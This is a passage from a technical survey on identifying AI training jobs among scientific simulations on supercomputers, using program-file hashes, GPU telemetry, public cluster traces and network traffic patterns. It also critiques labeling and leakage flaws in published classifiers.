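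A fuzzy hash changes only a little when the file changes a little. SSDeep, the fuzzy hash that the Basel researchers use, cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the contents, hashes each piece, and joins the results into a string. An edit to one part of the file affects only part of the string. To compare two files, SSDeep counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one string into the other, and converts the count into a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (practically identical).

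*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* uses 5,333 program files from 92 software packages that staff had installed on a cluster at the University of Basel. The researchers labeled each file by its folder name and computed fuzzy hashes of the whole file, the readable text inside it, and the names of its functions and variables. They trained a random forest on similarity scores between the hashes, leaving out all files from 19 packages to serve as unknown software.

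The average F1 score was 90%. The classifier correctly labeled 75% of the files from the held-back packages "unknown" and mislabeled the rest as packages in its training data. Function and variable names contributed 79% of the forest's feature importance, and the hash of the whole file only 7%. That makes sense, because changing the compiler can alter machine code throughout a file but leaves the programmer's function names the same.

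Even these labels had errors. The cluster had one package installed under two spellings, "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS". The random split put one spelling in the training data and the other among the unknown software, so the classifier's correct matches between them were counted as errors. The true recall on unknown software is probably somewhat higher than 75%.

*SIREN* describes a trial on users' own programs, which are harder to label than installed packages. The tool loads a small library into each new process to record the loaded modules and libraries, traces of the compiler, and fuzzy hashes of the program file. Twelve volunteers used it on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, between December 2024 and March 2025. They ran 13,448 jobs, but 11,782 of those came from one person who used only standard system commands.

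One volunteer ran the climate model ICON from 175 different program files in 64 jobs. Cryptographic hashes would not show that these files were related. Another program had a name and path that revealed nothing about what it was. When the researchers compared its similarity hashes with those of known programs, the ten closest matches were all versions of ICON. Comparing whole files alone would have missed six of these matches, which scored 0 on that measure but 82 on function names. The program's libraries also suggested climate work.

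This trial is a good demonstration, but it covered only one case and produced no error rate. The closest match scored 100 on every hash, so the two files were practically identical, and an ordinary hash might well have found the match too. The label "ICON" also originally came from a file name.

For Python jobs, SIREN identifies which packages the script imported from the files the interpreter has loaded into memory. In the trial, these included numerical packages such as NumPy and SciPy. Loading PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, would be strong evidence that a job was doing AI work, but it wouldn't show whether the job was training a model or running a finished one.

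File evidence and behavioral data therefore complement each other. A fuzzy hash is available as soon as a program starts, and it doesn't change with the input, the number of nodes or interference from other jobs. It could also supply better labels for training a classifier on telemetry. But the same file can do very different work in different runs, and only telemetry shows what it did in each one. A familiar program file with unfamiliar telemetry, or the reverse, might be worth a closer look. The Basel researchers list combining the two as future work.

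File evidence is also easy to lose. SIREN collected data only from users who chose to load it. It misses programs that have their libraries built in, and it can't yet collect data from inside containers, which package a program with its software environment and are a common way to distribute AI software. Fuzzy hashing of function names fails if the user strips those names from the file, which takes one standard command.

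### AI jobs beside simulation jobs

Three centers have published records that cover both AI jobs and other work. Each center used its own method to identify AI jobs, which affects what a comparison between the two can show.

At Indiana University, Weakley and colleagues (2023) used XALT records from two machines, Carbonate and Big Red 200, to list 645 programs that had run in GPU jobs. A panel of application experts reviewed the list alongside descriptions of users' projects and judged that 53% of the programs belonged to AI work. The AI programs ran 289,154 times for about 1.16 million hours, and the others ran 251,788 times for about 694,000 hours. AI programs also made up 53% of the runs, so the published 53% may count runs rather than programs. They accounted for 63% of the hours, and nearly all of those hours were Python.

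Expert judgment is better than a file name, especially for Python, because the panel could read what a project was for. But the panel looked for programs that were part of AI work, which can include preparing data or testing a finished model as well as training. The paper also doesn't directly compare the GPU utilization of AI programs with that of other programs. Its closest comparison is between the two machines in early 2023, when Carbonate had more AI work and Big Red 200 had more large simulations. Median utilization was fairly low on both, and high values were more common on Big Red 200, which also had newer GPUs.

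*Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compares machine learning (ML) jobs with "generic" ones on Lisa, a Dutch national cluster run by SURF. It uses 1.6 million job records from December 2021 to November 2022, and about five months of node readings taken every 30 seconds. The ML jobs seem to be simply those that ran on the 51 nodes with GPUs, and the generic jobs those that ran on the 287 nodes without. The paper justifies this split by reporting that, according to XALT, over 90% of the jobs on GPU nodes used ML libraries. However, one of its two examples of an ML library is CUDA, NVIDIA's general software for computing on GPUs, which simulations also use.

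| | ML jobs or GPU nodes | Generic jobs or CPU-only nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Median run time | 6.5 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Mean run time | 2.71 hours | 0.83 hours |
| Completed jobs that took an hour or less | 72% | 91% |
| Jobs on a single node | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Mean share of the node's main memory in use | 8.1% | 10.3% |

Some of these differences come from the hardware. The GPU nodes used a smaller share of their main memory, but they typically had twice as much of it, so they used more in gigabytes. The hardware's effect is clearest in power. GPU nodes made up 15% of the cluster and consumed 39% of its energy, roughly 3.6 times as much per node as the others. But the processors and GPUs in a typical GPU node have a combined power rating about ten times that of the processor in a CPU-only node, so a simulation running on those GPUs could have raised the power just as much. Chu and colleagues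 set out to help operators plan for two kinds of demand, and mixing the effects of hardware and workload matters little for that purpose. However, the figures can't show how AI and simulation differ on the same machine.

This problem doesn't arise in the Perlmutter GPU study, because all its jobs ran on nodes with the same type of GPU. The current version of the study by Cankur and colleagues, which covers 75,703 jobs from March 2025, doesn't separate AI from other work. The first version did, for a different set of 345,154 jobs from August to December 2023. It counted a job as ML if the Slurm submit line, the command used to submit the job, contained any of 18 keywords.

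Labeling jobs as machine learning (ML) or non-ML by keywords in the submission command is unreliable. A training job submitted with "sbatch run.sh" ends up in the non-ML group because nothing in the command identifies it, and a simulation could end up in the ML group because of a word in a folder name. The two groups overlapped in GPU utilization and in how unevenly jobs used their GPUs, but the true overlap could be smaller, because mislabeled jobs would make the groups look more alike than they are.

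The 2025 data show other reasons to expect overlap. Of the jobs with four GPUs, 12% never used three of them, so their average utilization couldn't exceed 25%. At 25%, such a job would look the same on this measure as a simulation that kept all four GPUs busy a quarter of the time. Average power adds limited information because it largely tracks utilization (the rank correlation across jobs was 0.78). Memory use also varied widely. Among jobs that requested GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55% never used more than half of it, while 17% came within 10% of the limit.

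Cankur and colleagues did find differences in how steadily jobs used their GPUs when they grouped the jobs by arithmetic unit, which is a possible clue to whether a job is AI. They measured the unsteadiness of a GPU's utilization as 1 minus the ratio of its average to its peak, so a GPU that averages 40% and peaks at 100% scores 0.6. Each job got the score of its least steady GPU. The median was 0.60 for jobs that used only the 64-bit units and 0.25 for jobs that used tensor cores and 32-bit units. The middle halves of the two groups (0.53 to 0.73 and 0.11 to 0.43) didn't overlap. But the second group had only 2,694 jobs, and nobody checked how many were AI.

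Finding a classifier's error rate requires choosing a rule and counting its mistakes on labeled jobs, not just comparing group averages. As a rough example, ML jobs in the SURF figures ran on average more than three times as long as generic ones, but a rule that flagged every completed job longer than an hour as ML would catch only 28% of the ML jobs and wrongly flag 9% of the generic ones. On a machine where most jobs are generic, many of the flags would be false.

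Even those rates would measure how well run time separates jobs on GPU nodes from jobs on CPU-only nodes, and the scheduler's log already records the node type without error. A proper test needs AI and simulation jobs that ran on the same kind of GPU, with labels that aren't based on the hardware or a keyword. Some public records from GPU clusters include labels for some of their jobs.

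## Public GPU cluster traces and what their labels cover

One of the most detailed of these public records comes from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center, whose TX-Gaia machine has 224 nodes with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes the collection, which had reached more than a million jobs. The center reads each GPU every tenth of a second, a hundred times as often as Perlmutter's administrators do. To protect users, it removed job names and folder names before releasing the data, so outsiders lack even the weak evidence that researchers had on Stampede and Mira for labeling users' jobs.

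The labels come from jobs that the MIT team ran itself. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents 3,430 jobs, each training a well-known neural network. The networks fall into ten basic designs and 26 classes, because many designs come in several versions. Image networks make up 86% of the jobs, and U-Net alone accounts for 1,431 jobs in nine versions. The only language models are BERT and DistilBERT, which are very small by today's standards, and each of the four graph networks has fewer than 40 jobs.

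### From 3,780 readings to 28 numbers

Tang and colleagues took one minute from each GPU's record, which gave 540 samples from seven sensors: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power draw. That makes 3,780 numbers. They put the readings on a common scale and then, for every pair of sensors j and k, multiplied the two readings at each moment t and added up the products:

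C(j, k) = Σₜ x(t, j) · x(t, k)

When j and k are the same sensor, the result is its variance, which measures how much its readings vary. When they differ, the result is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Seven sensors have seven variances and 21 covariances, or 28 numbers in total.

Suppose a GPU's scaled utilization is −1, 0 and 1 at three moments. If its scaled power is also −1, 0 and 1, the covariance is 2. If its power is instead 1, 0 and −1, the covariance is −2, although each sensor varies equally in both cases. Reordering the three moments changes neither result, so this method, like Taxonomist, discards the order of the readings.

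The 28 numbers are partly redundant because free and used memory add up to nearly the same total on every GPU. They probably also reflect how high or low the readings are, because the scaling routine the team used normally subtracts the average over all runs instead of each run's own average. A GPU that draws unusually high but steady power therefore still gets a large "variance".

### Why the first minute is harder

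A random forest trained on these numbers named the right network for 93.0% of the test series from the middle of a run, but for only 81.8% from the first minute. The team also tried other methods:

| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 variances and covariances | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, readings compressed by a standard method (PCA) | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
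| Support vector machine, same compressed readings | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM), all readings in order | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the start is harder to classify because jobs are still loading and preparing data, which may look much the same whatever network follows. Only the support vector machine did better on the first minute than on the middle one. The recurrent network processes the samples in order, but in the middle minute it did no better than a forest that ignores order. Order may matter little within a minute, or, as the team suspects, the network may have overfitted, learning accidental details of the training data.

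In a further test with XGBoost, variance in GPU utilization and variance in power draw were among the most useful features for identifying which network a GPU was training.

A later study, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), used whole runs instead of single minutes. It divided each run into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the mean or standard deviation of every sensor in each window. With 100 windows, a two-hour job gets one value per sensor every 72 seconds, which preserves the broad course of the run but not individual training steps. The best models exceeded 95% accuracy. Models that used the largest Fourier coefficients, which measure the strongest regular cycles in a series, were almost as accurate.

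Weiss and colleagues report an improvement of five percentage points over their own 90% baseline, but the gain over the earlier study's 93.0% is about two points. The improvement also requires data from the whole run, so a center can't label a job until it has ended.

### When one job is in both the training and test data

All these scores may be too high because series from the same job could be in both the training and test sets. A job that uses several GPUs produces one series per GPU, all with the same label. The first-minute data contain 18,238 series from at most 3,430 jobs, an average of more than five per job. Tang and colleagues used 80% of the series for training and 20% for testing, and they don't describe keeping a job's series together. Weiss and colleagues, who had 19,481 series from the same jobs, don't either. Their splitting routine keeps class proportions the same in both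 sets but ignores which job a series belongs to.

This kind of overlap is called leakage. GPUs working on the same training job normally run the same network on equal portions of the data at the same time, so their records can be nearly identical. If one record is in the classifier's training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can succeed by recognizing that job, without learning anything that would help with a new one.

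A random split by series would make such overlap very common. For a test series from a job with n GPUs, the probability that the other n − 1 series also land in the test data, leaving none from that job in the training data, is about 0.2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 20% for a job with two GPUs and 0.16% for a job with five. Whatever the mix of job sizes, the expected share of test series with no series from the same job in the training data can't exceed the number of jobs divided by the number of series, or 3,430 / 18,238 = 19%. The expected share that do have one is therefore at least 81%.

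If a classifier correctly labeled every series that has a twin but only 70% of the others, its measured accuracy would be 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.70, or about 94%, but its accuracy on new jobs would be 70%.

The published results don't show how much leakage inflated the real scores. The random forest scored two to three points higher on middle minutes, which cover the same moments in twins, than on random minutes, which usually don't. Leakage would produce this gap, but some random minutes fall in the start-up phase, which would also lower the score. The first minutes of twins coincide too, and accuracy there was only about 82%, so having a twin doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Repeating the test with all of a job's series on the same side of the train-test split would show the size of the effect.

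Even that might not be strict enough. The MIT team ran some networks more than a hundred times each, using standard code and public datasets, so two separate jobs can also be near-copies. A stricter test would hold out whole datasets, users or machines. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), which predicts from job records whether jobs will be ready to use their GPUs, keeps each machine's records on the same side of the split and calls a random split optimistic.

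The same study also checks whether the features leak the outcome. One field measures how long a job took to become ready, which the system can fill in only after the outcome is known. This field alone would rank a random positive case above a random negative one about 96% of the time, so the researchers excluded it. The SURF labels have a similar weakness, since they seem to follow the node type.

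### No simulations among the labeled jobs

Every labeled job in the MIT set is deep learning training. The scores measure how well a classifier distinguishes one network from another, such as ResNet from U-Net. They don't measure whether it can distinguish AI training from simulation, since a program that labeled every job "AI training" would be right every time. Without labeled simulations, nobody can use the set to calculate how often a classifier would mistake a simulation for AI training (its false-positive rate). Given a molecular dynamics job, the classifier would return the name of one of the 26 networks, because it has no "unknown" category.

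Samsi and colleagues include the problem of telling AI jobs from other kinds of computing among the open questions for the MIT dataset, and Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications. MIT's announcement of the challenge refers to "known deep-learning jobs" and sets a goal of 95% accuracy in identifying the type of job.

Some later papers describe the results more broadly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, describes the 95% as accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. It warns that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on few hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites that report but describes the result as 95% accuracy in "identifying AI training". Partly on this basis, Ansari rates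 the method as deployable now where users cooperate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* also credits Tang and colleagues with separating machine learning from other computing, although its own tests do include other computing.

A classifier that can separate 26 networks by their GPU readings hasn't learned to separate networks as a group from other programs, such as simulations. This second task may be difficult, since ResNet-50, one of the networks in the MIT set, fell into the same power group as the molecular dynamics code LAMMPS in the Minos experiments.

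In *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, Li, Arora and colleagues studied 74,820 jobs that 191 users ran at the MIT center over 125 days. Most of the GPU work was deep learning and other machine learning, but users also ran data visualization, data analysis and scientific computing. The public data therefore probably include some simulations, but they are not labeled.

The users' AI jobs were also less regular than standard networks running from start to finish. Many were for writing code, fixing errors or trying out settings. The median GPU job kept the multiprocessors 16% busy, activity switched irregularly between idle and busy phases, and 40% of multi-GPU jobs left some GPUs idle. A classifier trained on the labeled set could therefore do worse on the users' AI jobs.

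### Traces from company clusters

Companies have published larger records, mainly to help researchers design better schedulers and networks. Microsoft's Philly trace, from 2017, covers 117,325 jobs. Weng, Xiao and colleagues point out in *MLaaS in the Wild* that more than 82% of these jobs ran on a single GPU and that the trace doesn't name the GPU models. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released its Helios trace from clusters it had built for deep learning.

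Alibaba has published several traces. Weng and colleagues describe the 2020 trace, which covers 6,742 GPUs and more than 1,300 users. Alibaba describes its Lingjun trace as covering a cluster of more than 800 machines in 2023. The 2025 trace contains 23,871 inference workloads from 156 services, according to *IA-MoE* (2026). Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected the newest and largest trace over six months on 155,410 GPUs of many types. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) uses this trace to estimate how much AI clusters could reduce their electricity demand.

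| Trace | What it records | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|
| Philly, 2017 | Use of CPUs, GPUs, memory and network every minute; scheduler and output logs | All jobs are deep learning training |
| Helios, 2020 | Scheduler records | Clusters for deep learning |
| Alibaba, 2020 | Resource requests and use, from readings every 15 seconds | Training and inference mixed without labels; names for some applications |
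| Alibaba Lingjun, 2023 | Job times and resource use of each worker | All jobs are deep learning training; framework and model named |
| Alibaba, 2025 | CPU and memory requirements of services | All workloads are inference |
| Alibaba, 2026 | Hourly GPU use and average multiprocessor activity, but no power | Six job types |

The 2020 trace lacks labels because Alibaba's scheduler has no information about the programs inside the containers it handles. Weng and colleagues examined some workloads by hand and added names such as "click-through rate prediction", which identify the purpose but not always whether the job was training. About 18% of the program instances barely used a GPU because they fetched data or coordinated other machines. A node can therefore be part of a training job without its readings looking like training, even on an AI cluster.

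This trace would also be prone to leakage. About 65% of the tasks ran at least five times, and 5% of the users submitted 77% of the instances, so a random split would put many repeats in both the training and the test data.

Lingjun has the most specific labels of the company traces, including models such as GPT and Llama that the MIT set lacks, but researchers mostly use it for other purposes. *EPIC* (2026), for example, uses its job sizes to simulate network traffic. The job types in the 2026 trace could help separate training from inference, but hourly figures are far too coarse to show a training step. None of these traces includes labeled scientific simulations for comparison, because the companies run these clusters for AI.

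The public data from Blue Waters, a scientific supercomputer at the University of Illinois, cover 10.5 million jobs over 80 months. Samsi and colleagues say the data include hardware counters and minute-by-minute CPU and GPU readings, but they list no labels for AI jobs. The SURF data used by Chu and colleagues are also public and include both AI and scientific jobs. But the released job file gives each job's node type and not the libraries it used, so other researchers can't correct the labels. Perlmutter would be a better source, since AI and simulation jobs share its GPU nodes, but Cankur and colleagues say they can't release the telemetry because it comes from a US Department of Energy site.

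### The missing dataset

A public dataset for this question would need AI training and production simulation codes, labeled and run on the same machines. Small test kernels are not enough, because a production code also reads input, balances work between GPUs and saves its state. The dataset would need:

- **Programs:** widely used GPU codes such as GROMACS, LAMMPS and a climate model, along with training runs of current language, image and scientific models. Each should run with many inputs and on different numbers of nodes. Inference should have its own label, as should jobs that combine AI with simulation.
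- **Hardware:** the same type of GPU for all classes, and a second machine to show whether the results transfer.
- **Labels:** evidence that doesn't depend on the node type or job name, such as the program file, the loaded libraries and the user's own description. For Python jobs, someone has to confirm whether the script trained a model.
- **Readings:** complete records from start to finish, at least once a second, with some faster samples for short training steps. They should include the number formats in use and the traffic between GPUs, which the MIT sensors don't measure.
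- **Groups:** anonymous codes for the job, user, project and program version, so that researchers can keep related runs on one side of a split.

A center could create part of this by running the programs itself, as the MIT team did, but it would also need a random sample of users' jobs, which staff would label before removing the names.

The number of simulation jobs determines how low a false-positive rate the dataset can establish. If a classifier makes no false flags among n independent jobs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 simulation jobs without an error, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Eight GPU records from the same job count as one job.

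## Network traffic of AI training and of simulation

Traffic between processors is a promising way to tell AI training from simulation because it depends on how a program divides its work. Simulations usually assign each processor a region of the simulated space, while AI training often assigns each one a share of the training examples. The MIT sensors didn't measure this traffic.

### Ring all-reduce

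In data-parallel training, every worker (here, one GPU) holds a full copy of the model. Each worker computes a gradient, a list with one correction per weight, and an all-reduce operation then adds up the gradients. If all workers sent their gradients to one machine, its network connection would become a bottleneck. A ring all-reduce avoids this by having each worker send only to the next worker and receive only from the previous one.

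Suppose workers A, B and C have the gradients (1, 2, 3), (10, 20, 30) and (100, 200, 300).

1. A sends its first number to B, B sends its second to C, and C sends its third to A. Each receiver adds the number to its own, so B now has 11 in first place, C has 220 in second and A has 303 in third.
2. Each worker passes on the partial sum it has just made. C now has the complete sum 111, A has 222 and B has 333.
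3. In two more rounds, the workers pass the complete sums around the ring until all three have (111, 222, 333).

Each worker has sent four numbers. In general, N workers cut a gradient of size S into N pieces, and each worker sends one piece in each of 2(N − 1) rounds:

traffic per worker = 2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S

A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each has a gradient of 14 GB. With 64 workers, each piece of the gradient is about 219 MB, and each worker sends 126 pieces, or about 27.6 GB, per training step. With 512 workers, each sends 27.9 GB, so adding workers barely changes how much each one sends.

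### Halo exchange

Now take a simulation in which each processor holds a cube of grid points and swaps its outer layers with its neighbors. If the cube has n points on a side, each value takes b bytes and the halo is h points deep, then

traffic per processor = 6 × h × n² × b

A processor that holds a cube with 256 points per side, 8-byte values and a one-point halo sends 6 × 65,536 × 8 bytes, or about 3.1 MB, per variable per time step. This is 2.3% of the 134 MB that the cube holds per variable. Some methods also need values from diagonal neighbors, which raises the number of partners from six to 26 but adds only about 25 KB.

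Unlike in a ring, adding processors reduces how much data each one sends. If a center spreads the same grid over eight times as many processors, each cube is 128 points wide and each processor sends only 0.8 MB per variable.

| | Ring all-reduce | Halo exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sent per worker per step in the examples | 27.6 GB | 3.1 MB per variable |
| What sets the volume | Number of weights | Surface of each processor's part of the grid |
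| Partners | Sends to one, receives from one | Swaps with six, or up to 26 |
| Timing | Once per training step, during or after the backward pass | Every time step |

The volumes per step differ by a factor of almost 9,000, but an operator usually sees bytes per second. Suppose the training step takes ten seconds, while the simulation has five variables and takes ten milliseconds per time step. The training job then sends 2.8 GB per second and the simulation 1.6 GB per second. A monitor that reads the traffic counters every ten seconds would show steady loads of similar size for both jobs.

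### Programs that don't fit the contrast

In many simulations, processors need data from more than their neighbors. A three-dimensional Fourier transform works along one axis at a time, and between axes the processors have to redistribute the grid so that each one holds complete lines of points along the next axis. A processor may send nearly its whole cube, about 134 MB per variable in the example, divided among many others.

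Other simulations use all-reduce, as training does. The conjugate gradient method, a common way to solve large systems of equations, uses it repeatedly to compute a sum over the whole grid. Each of these operations carries a few bytes, rather than the gigabytes carried in training, so a log of operation names without sizes would be misleading.

Training traffic also varies. If each worker stores only a share of the weights, the workers must collect the rest for the forward pass, usually collect them again for the backward pass, and combine the gradients so that each worker receives the part it needs. None of these three operations is an all-reduce, and each worker sends (N − 1)/N × S in each of them, for a total of 41.3 GB per worker in the example.

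Pipeline training places successive layers of the model on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its results to the next and receives gradients back, in messages of constant size. This traffic looks much like a halo exchange along a line. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text goes to a few specialized parts of the network that may be on different GPUs, so every GPU may need to send data to many others, as in a Fourier transform. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), which models the performance of such systems, notes that production systems combine several of these methods.

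In a combined run, all-reduce can take a small share of the communication time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) profiles the training of a model with 175 billion weights on a Japanese cluster with 800 GPUs. On 32 nodes, one GPU in the first stage of the pipeline spent 91.2% of its communication time on pipeline sends and receives and 3.8% on all-reduce. On 64 nodes, the shares were 89.1% and 4.6%. These are shares of time, which can include waiting, and not of bytes. Even so, a detector that looked only for large all-reduces could easily miss a run like this.

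The list of communication partners also can't always distinguish training from simulation. *The Power of Indirection* (2026), a paper on switch design, uses communication at constant offsets as a test pattern typical of scientific computing and ring all-reduce as one typical of machine learning. But workers in a ring also communicate at a constant offset; worker 5, for example, always sends to worker 6. A simulation that cuts its grid into slabs connects the same neighbors, although it sends data in both directions.

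### What port counters show

A network port's byte count doesn't identify the operation. It may include file traffic, and it covers only data that left the node.

Suppose the 64 training workers in the example are spread over eight nodes with eight GPUs each. A ring normally passes through all the GPUs in a node before moving to the next node, so only one transfer in eight crosses the network. The GPUs in each node send 220 GB per step in total, but only 27.6 GB of that crosses the network. If eight ports share this load equally, each counts about 3.4 GB. The rest of the 220 GB travels over NVLink, where GPU counters can register it.

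A training run that fits on one node sends no gradients over the network. In the Japanese project, which used the cluster only to develop language models, 76.9% of the jobs ran on a single node, but they used only 1.8% of the GPU time. Port counters could therefore still monitor most of the computing by GPU time.

Centers have traditionally logged a program's MPI calls to see its communication operations instead of just bytes. *ucTrace* (Gencer, Issa and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools that do this and notes that widely used ones such as mpiP and Score-P don't show which network card carried a message. AI training, however, commonly uses NVIDIA's own communication library, NCCL, whose operations are not MPI calls, so a tool that intercepts only MPI calls can produce a nearly empty log for a job that is moving terabytes.

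The same gap can affect hardware counters if a center collects them through MPI. On Aurora, Argonne's current large machine, HPE's version of MPI can collect the network card's counters for any MPI program, according to *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025). For programs that don't use MPI, the center would need another collector, such as LDMS.

*MCCL* (2026) describes how NCCL sends data between nodes. The GPU puts a request in a queue, and a helper process on the CPU picks it up and starts the transfer. The data can go from GPU memory to the network card without passing through the CPU. NCCL also splits each large operation over several parallel channels, so measurements at a single point are incomplete. According to *NIXT* (2026), NCCL chooses a ring, a tree or another layout depending on the operation, the message size and the hardware.

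In newer systems, the GPU can start a transfer itself by writing to a register on the network card. Baydamirli and Unat (2026) explain in *SigmaTrace* that tools running on the CPU can't see these operations, and that the card's counters can't attribute traffic to a particular GPU or process. Their tool substitutes ordinary memory for the register, records each request the GPU writes there, and forwards it to the card. Tracing CPU-initiated operations slowed an all-reduce on 128 GPUs by 1.3%.

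Operators can therefore get detailed records, but only from inside the job. SigmaTrace loads a library into the user's program. NCCL Inspector, which *NIXT* builds on, is a plug-in that records each collective operation. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) combines customized NCCL logs with records from the switches to link network readings to individual AI applications.

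A log of NCCL operations still wouldn't prove that a job is AI. *The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (2024) reports a non-AI program that ran up to 4.9 times as fast after its developers replaced MPI with NCCL and rewrote its computations for NVIDIA GPUs. Some MPI libraries also use a GPU library internally for collective operations. The sizes and order of the operations would be better evidence than the name of the library.

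### Fingerprints from MPI logs

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to recognize programs by their communication long before AI training was common on supercomputers. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) wanted to check whether users ran the work they had received computing time for. The data came from IPM, a tool that intercepts MPI calls and logs their number, type, size and communication partners.

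Peisert trained classifiers mostly on runs with 64 processors and tested them on runs with 256. The features included the number of communication partners and the ratio of messages between two processors to collective operations. With one row of data per processor, the results were poor, and none of the four methods recognized the astrophysics code Cactus. With one row per job, containing averages and separate figures for processors 0 and 1, two of the methods identified eight of nine test runs correctly. Peisert explains that processor 0 often coordinates the job while processor 1 is typical of the rest, so rows for all the others add little information and obscure the difference.

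Nine runs are far too few to establish an error rate, and three of them were the same program with different settings. But the design is stricter than a random split, because the classifier had to recognize a program at a scale it hadn't seen. Peisert also considered users who disguise a program by making it imitate another program's communication, and argued that this would probably slow the disguised program, perhaps substantially.

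Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, used a much larger set of 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs. Each row described one log entry, such as a processor sending 26 messages of 599,136 bytes to processor 1. A random forest reached an average F1 score of 88.3%, and a simpler method that treats every feature as independent reached 80.7%.

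These scores measure how well the classifier identified a program from a single log entry. A job has many entries, so a vote among the predictions for them might identify the job's program more reliably. However, the researchers split the data by entry, so entries from the same run could be in both the training and the test data. They also duplicated entries from programs with few logs before the split, so some test entries may have been exact copies of training entries. Accuracy on new runs could therefore be higher or lower than 88.3%.

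When the classifier made a mistake, it usually confused programs that use the same kind of algorithm or the same numerical library. The hardest program to identify was PARATEC, a materials code based on Fourier transforms, which had a recall of 63.1% and was often mistaken for VASP, another materials code. Whalen and colleagues therefore expected to do better at recognizing broad classes of algorithm, such as structured grids or dense linear algebra, though they didn't test this. They also found that the communication of NAMD, a molecular dynamics program, changed visibly with the arrangement of the molecules.

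The errors stay within a class, which is encouraging because telling AI from simulation requires only a broad class. But none of the 29 programs was an AI program, and the method depends on MPI logs. More recent MPI tools give even finer detail. *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns* (2025) describes markers that programmers can place around a halo exchange so that a profiler records its message sizes, sources and destinations separately. A center can't expect every user's code to contain such markers.

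### Network totals at the Galician center

Simple byte counts can also carry information about a job. *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers* (Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas, 2023) compared 11 metrics from the Galician supercomputing center (CESGA) in Spain, including processor use, temperature, power, memory and network traffic. The data covered 302 multi-node jobs from June and July 2018, excluding routine system tasks such as backups.

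The jobs had no labels, so the researchers grouped similar ones and measured how distinct the groups were. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a job's average distance a to others in its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Bytes received over the network gave the best result, 0.598 with four groups, followed by bytes sent at 0.580. All 11 metrics together reached only 0.523. On 1,500 jobs from 2019, the best score from network traffic was 0.858, but the team didn't try the other nine metrics on that set, so it couldn't confirm that network traffic was still best.

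In *KPIs-Based Clustering and Visualization of HPC jobs* (2023), the same researchers found that processor metrics gave the best groups, which differed from their earlier result. They analyzed 9,006 jobs over ten months and described each metric by statistical features of its time series instead of a compressed version of the series. The ranking of metrics therefore seems to depend on the jobs and the method.

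Neither result measures accuracy. A silhouette score can be high because the groups separate large jobs from small ones, or busy jobs from idle ones. Without labels, nobody can check whether a group corresponds to a program, let alone to AI training.

### Measurements on AI clusters

Konishi and colleagues also published port readings from two language-model jobs. On the busiest node of a 64-node job, all eight ports peaked at about 22.6 GB per second. In a 32-node job, six ports reached about 18.9 GB per second and the other two only 8.0, so traffic can differ widely between ports on the same node during training. At the same moments, NVLink traffic per GPU averaged 502 GB per second in the larger job and 114.5 in the smaller one. The comparison is rough because the port figures are averages over about a minute and the NVLink figures are close to instantaneous, but most of the traffic clearly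 stayed inside the node.

Konishi and colleagues acknowledge that the one-minute averages also hide the bursts within each training step. The switch counters added up the traffic of all jobs in that part of the cluster. A six-node job was using the same switches during the 32-node job, so the readings couldn't show which traffic belonged to which job.

Faster measurements can recover the bursts. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes switches that record traffic every microsecond, and reports that large collective operations consist of many dependent messages of only a few megabytes, each lasting around ten microseconds. Message size is therefore a weaker clue for telling training from simulation, since one face of the 256-point cube with five variables is also a message of about 2.6 MB. A long, unbroken sequence of such messages would be more informative than the size of any one.

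The most detailed results come from flow records, in which a switch logs the source, destination, size, start time and duration of each transfer. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used them on a commercial training platform whose operator can't see how customers set up their jobs. The software puts GPUs that exchange data in the same group, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, because traffic inside a machine, which would connect those groups, doesn't pass through the switches. From one minute of records, it found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the users confirmed the result.

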